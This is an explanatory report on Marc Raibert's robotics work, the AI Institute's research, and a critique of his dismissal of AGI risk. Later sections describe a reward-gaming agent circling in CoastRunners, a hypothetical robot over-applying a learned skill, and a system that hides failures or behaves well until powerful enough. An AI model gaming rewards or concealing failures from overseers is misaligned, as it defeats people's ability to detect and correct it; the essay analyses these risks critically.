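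Nexithon Technologies' *The Air Force Bought a Dispatcher, Not a Humanoid* (2026) puts the small contract at $1,999,698, with Asylon as the main contractor and Agility as the hardware supplier. It runs for 18 months and aims to let one person supervise at least five robots, according to 商傳媒's *美國空軍引進雙足人形機器人 投入戰機維修檢測* (2026), a report from Taiwan. In the same report, Agility's president, Daniel Diez, described defence logistics as a natural next step for Digit.

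The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that Asylon's four-legged DroneDog is a Spot with a security package added, so Boston Dynamics is involved in the same programme. Neither company is breaking the 2022 pledge, because inspecting an aircraft does not put a weapon on the robot. But the depot also maintains F-15 fighters, and a robot that helps return one to service sooner helps keep a weapon in use. A strict reading of Boston Dynamics' ban on enabling weapons could cover that, though the company presumably reads it as a ban only on robots that carry, aim or fire weapons.

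## Artificial intelligence: the question of threat and the Institute's aims

In 2021 Raibert told *60 Minutes* that Atlas could walk in a circle but could not go and find a soda. The next year he founded an institute to build robots that could do such tasks. Hyundai Motor Group (2022) announced it on August 12 as the Boston Dynamics AI Institute and said that Hyundai and Boston Dynamics would invest more than $400 million in it. That is over four times what Boston Dynamics received from DARPA, the Army and the Navy from 2011 to 2013. The Institute has its main office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and another in Zurich. It later became The AI Institute and is now the Robotics and AI (RAI) Institute.

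### Athletic and cognitive intelligence

In an interview probably from January 2024, Raibert told WIRED's Will Knight that he had long been frustrated by how much work it took to get a robot to do each new thing. Athletic skill was coming along well, he said, "but we need the cognitive part". On the Lex Fridman Podcast a few weeks later, he also said, more lightly, that some people thought he was in a rut after decades of work on locomotion, so he wanted to try something else.

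Raibert told Fridman that he counts a robot's mechanical design as part of its athletic intelligence. As an example of cognitive intelligence, he described planning his trip to the interview. It started at 9:30 and the map showed a 20-minute walk, so he left the house at nine. Most robots can't do even that much planning, and skilled people have to spend a long time programming them for each task. Raibert thought this was probably the biggest barrier to making money from robots, even those that already move well.

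Raibert does not think the athletic side is finished, especially where hands are involved. Researchers have worked on robot manipulation for 50 years and are still nowhere near human ability. He thinks this is because they are too cautious. A robot usually works out the shape of an object, grasps it carefully and then moves it. Raibert's friend Matt Mason, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, once analysed a film of the television cook Julia Child and found about 40 ways of handling things, such as nudging, rolling and flattening, none of which was a grasp. Raibert wants robots to try more of this, though he expects them to fail more often for a while and calls the idea a theory that may not work.

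### Teaching a robot to repair a bicycle

The Institute's Watch Understand Do project is Raibert's main example of joining the two kinds of intelligence. A robot would watch a person do a job, work out what the person was doing and then do it. Raibert compares this to on-the-job training and admits that it is "sort of science fiction".

The team started with simple bicycle repairs, such as fitting a seat by sliding one tube into another and latching it in place. The raw video doesn't mark where one act ends and the next begins, so the robot first has to divide it into separate acts, such as picking up a part, putting it down and stacking another on top. The robot then has to describe each act and match it to a skill it already has. Other researchers at the Institute were developing those skills separately.

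Fridman asked whether a robot could do this without a built-in model of a bicycle. Raibert thought it could, noting that the two of them had walked into an unfamiliar room and adjusted a chair without anyone explaining the room to them. He takes intelligence to be "understanding a situation even though it wasn't explained".

A second project, Inspect Diagnose Fix, aims to have robots do what a dishwasher repairer does. In early 2024, Spot robots collected temperatures, gauge readings and sounds from industrial machines, but they did not interpret the data or repair anything. Raibert's rule for such long projects is "stepping stones to moonshots", which means showing a tangible result at least once a year.

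He was cautious about how much machine learning would contribute to this. Language models work on words, and he pointed out that the pixels in a camera image are not like words. Atlas's best performances at the time relied mostly on model predictive control, in which a computer uses a model of the robot's body to predict how it will move over the next few moments and choose the best forces. Raibert expected that combining this method with machine learning would work best.

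The bicycle work was at an early stage when Knight visited. Le Fil Robotique, summarising reporting by the trade publication The Robot Report, describes a more recent demonstration in which simulated robots practise rolling a tyre. Each skill takes a few hours to learn on a single graphics processor. That is fast, but the robots are practising a movement, and it is much harder to build a robot that can work out a repair by watching it done.

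### The promise on ethics, and a new owner

When the Institute was founded, Robotics & Automation News (2022) listed "ethics and policy" as one of its four core technical areas, along with cognitive AI, athletic AI and "organic hardware design", the Institute's term for its work on robot bodies. But Hyundai's announcement named only the other three as areas for investment. According to Grzybowski's report of Raibert's Boston University talk in September 2024, the ethics area was by then called "Ethics and Society".

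The Institute's shopping-mall survey of visitors who drove Spot is useful research on how people feel about a robot under their own control, but it doesn't address what a robot might do after learning a task in a way nobody intended. Raibert's founding statement promised robots that are "safer working with people", which most naturally means robots that don't injure the person next to them.

The Institute's future is now uncertain. SoftBank completed its purchase from Hyundai in November 2026. Neither side has disclosed the terms, and SoftBank declined to comment. Le Fil Robotique also reports, citing several sources, that the original $400 million is gone. Nobody has said whether the Institute will keep its independence or its research priorities. SoftBank has bought or financed several robotics companies that could use the work on learning and simulation, so that work looks fairly safe.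 A commercial reason to protect the ethics work is harder to see.

### Raibert's argument about AGI

Knight asked Raibert whether recent advances in AI might bring new risks. "I'm not afraid at all," Raibert said. He was a little surprised that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, were calling for caution so publicly.

He gave his reasons to Fridman, in about three minutes near the end of their interview. Fridman had asked whether machines would ever reach human or superhuman intelligence. Raibert said that the conversation about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, puzzled him. His argument went roughly as follows:

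1. People are not threatened by other people who are smarter than they are.
2. A computer could be smarter than people and still be under their control, as computers generally are.
3. A catastrophe is possible but not worth worrying about.
4. Every technology has benefits and risks, and a technology as deadly as the car is still a boon.

Raibert asked why we should "assume" that smarter computers are a threat. This is a weaker position than saying AI is safe, and it leaves the people who worry to make their case. Fridman made it briefly, Raibert answered, and the interview moved on to another subject.

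### Smarter people

Raibert opened by asking Fridman whether anyone in the world was smarter than he was. Fridman said there absolutely was, and that he did not find it threatening.

Most people would answer the same way, but probably because even the smartest person alive has one body, sleeps, needs other people's help and can go to prison, not because intelligence is harmless. That person is also far closer to Fridman in intelligence than the machine Fridman raised in reply, which would be 100 or 10,000 times smarter than people. Some clever people are a threat, such as gifted swindlers. Raibert said in 2018 that "people are scary", so it is odd that he uses people here as a reassuring example.

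He is right, though, that greater intelligence alone does not make a machine dangerous. A smarter machine is dangerous only if its goals conflict with people's interests or disregard them, and it has the power to act on those goals. The disagreement is therefore about what smarter machines would try to do and whether people could stop them.

### Control

Raibert said computers "could easily be smarter but still available to us or under our control". Fridman replied by raising the problem of misalignment, in which a machine pursues goals or uses methods that its makers and users did not intend. Such a machine could cause great harm without rebelling, while doing what people programmed it to do, and if it were much smarter than they were, they might not notice in time.

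A small version of this could happen in the Institute's own bicycle workshop. Suppose a robot learns that pulling harder usually frees a stuck seat post. It then pulls harder on a rusted one and bends the frame. The robot did what it had learned to do, and nobody had thought to tell it to avoid damaging the frame.

Raibert's confidence makes sense given the machines he has spent his life with. An engineer who writes a controller for a hopping robot knows what each part is for and can change it, whereas people who train a machine know less about its parts. Raibert described the difference when he told Knight that, in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), the machine finds its own way "rather than someone hand-designing a solution". His ideal robot also handles situations that nobody has explained to it. As the Institute gets closer to that ideal, he can rely less on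 what is generally true of computers.

Evidence also comes from outside robotics. In 2016 OpenAI described a program its researchers had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by rewarding it for points. The program steered the boat in circles instead of finishing the race, hit the same few targets each time they reappeared, and outscored human players. The researchers could see what had gone wrong, and only a game was at stake. Raibert said only that smarter computers *could* remain under control, and this example does not refute that. But it does mean that developers have to show that they control a particular system, rather than assume they do because it is a computer.

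### Setting fire to the atmosphere

Raibert answered Fridman by comparing the question to the film *Oppenheimer*, in which scientists consider whether the first atomic explosion might ignite everything on Earth. He said of an AI catastrophe, "I guess it's possible," but he didn't think it was "worth worrying about".

In 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely. A 1946 Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, written up after the first test, explained why. To spread through the air, the reaction would have to release energy faster than the hot gas lost it. The report concluded that the gas would lose energy faster, so the reaction would stop.

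So the episode is a poor precedent for ignoring a risk. People can stop worrying about igniting the atmosphere because somebody checked, using physics that was already fairly well understood. No comparable calculation exists for misaligned AI. The question would also be harder to settle permanently, because developers keep building new systems, while the laws of nuclear physics stay the same.

Raibert could reasonably reply that nobody can calculate the odds of every imagined disaster, and that a demand for proof of safety would have stopped most inventions. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe should at least explain how it would happen, and Fridman's sketch had little detail. But with this reply Raibert would give up the comparison with Los Alamos and have only his own judgement that the danger is remote. Perhaps he meant just that an engineer who builds robots can leave this worry to others.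 In that case, someone else would still have to check the risk.

### Cars

Raibert ended by weighing opportunity against risk. Cars pollute, and by his figure they kill about 1.25 million people a year worldwide, yet he thinks they are a boon to humankind. They are becoming safer, and at least some are becoming cleaner. He said every technology he could name has a similar story.

This works well for robots. If a robot falls on someone in a warehouse, the accident is terrible for that person, but everyone can see what happened and engineers can change the design before the next robot ships. Many harms from AI software can also be seen and corrected in this way.

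The comparison assumes that people will notice a harm in time to stop it, which is what Fridman was questioning. Car crashes happen one at a time, and each leaves plenty of survivors to learn from it. A good safety record built up from many small failures is little reassurance about a failure that permits no second attempt. The example of cars also only partly supports Raibert, because the carbon dioxide from their exhausts stays in the atmosphere long after anyone decides to fix the problem. And cars became safer partly because people worried enough to demand seat belts, crash tests and traffic laws.

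Raibert's comparison with the car would be strongest with evidence that dangerous AI will fail in small, visible ways before it can fail in a way people cannot undo. Engineers would then have time to learn, as they did with cars. The comparison does not hold if a capable system can hide its failures, or behaves well only until it has enough power that it no longer needs to. Raibert did not address this possibility, and Fridman did not press him on it.

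### How fast Raibert expects progress

Raibert seems to be calm at least as much because he expects progress to be slow as because of the argument he gave Fridman. After telling Knight that he was not afraid, he said people worry about robots taking every job, while his team was trying to get them to do one, or a couple. He said robots might get there someday, "but it's going to be a long haul".

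Raibert knows as much about this as anyone, but his answer is about robots, and Musk and Altman were warning about AI in general. A program that writes code or breaks into computers doesn't need hands. Raibert's remarks to Fridman are consistent with this. He said that computers were already smarter than people in some things and "not even close" in others, and that a proper answer would need a detailed menu of abilities. That is a better approach than asking what year AGI will arrive. It also means that slow progress on one ability, such as bicycle repair, is weak evidence about the others.

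Raibert has been moderately hopeful about the business of robots. In early 2024 he thought they were very close to paying for themselves, but not yet doing so, and that probably only warehouse robots made money, apart from the fixed arms in factories. He expected prices to fall considerably. He avoided humanoids at first because he cared about what a robot could do and thought the human shape was partly cosmetic. He changed his mind after seeing people's reactions to them, which he told Knight were ten times as strong as their reactions to anything else.

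By October 2026 Raibert was saying that the industry's expectations were too optimistic. Haberler's *Boston Dynamics kurucusu Raibert, Tesla'nın robot hedefi için 'muhtemelen hayır' dedi* (2026), a Turkish news report, covers his appearance at the AI Everything event in Abu Dhabi, where he answered "probably not" when asked about a Tesla goal of producing billions of humanoid robots in five years.

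That goal may be a garbled version of what Musk has said. *Elon Musk says robots could outnumber humans* (Gomez, 2026) reports a prediction of more than one billion humanoids within ten years. BNN Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026) mentions only millions from Tesla's assembly lines in the coming years. Raibert's "probably not" therefore rules out the most extreme forecast but doesn't show what he thinks of the milder ones. In 2024 he had judged Tesla's Optimus to be behind Atlas but said of Musk that he "wouldn't count him out for anything".

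Others in the field are cautious too. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, which sells humanoids and so has an interest in promoting them, said in August 2026 that truly versatile ones could be five to ten years away if development goes slowly (International Business Times, *Unitree Founder Says Humanoid Robots May Take a Decade To Jump To*, 2026). Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, is more pessimistic. He wrote that "today's humanoid robots will not learn how to be dexterous", however much investors spend on training them (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Raibert agrees with Brooks that hands are the hard part, but he founded the Institute on the bet that robots can learn to use them.

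Investors are still betting on a large market. BNN Bloomberg cites forecasts of $200 billion by 2035 from Barclays and $5 trillion by 2050 from Morgan Stanley. According to Pearl, Boston Dynamics now expects to manufacture humanoids on a large scale, so Raibert's warning about the industry's optimism may apply to the company he founded.
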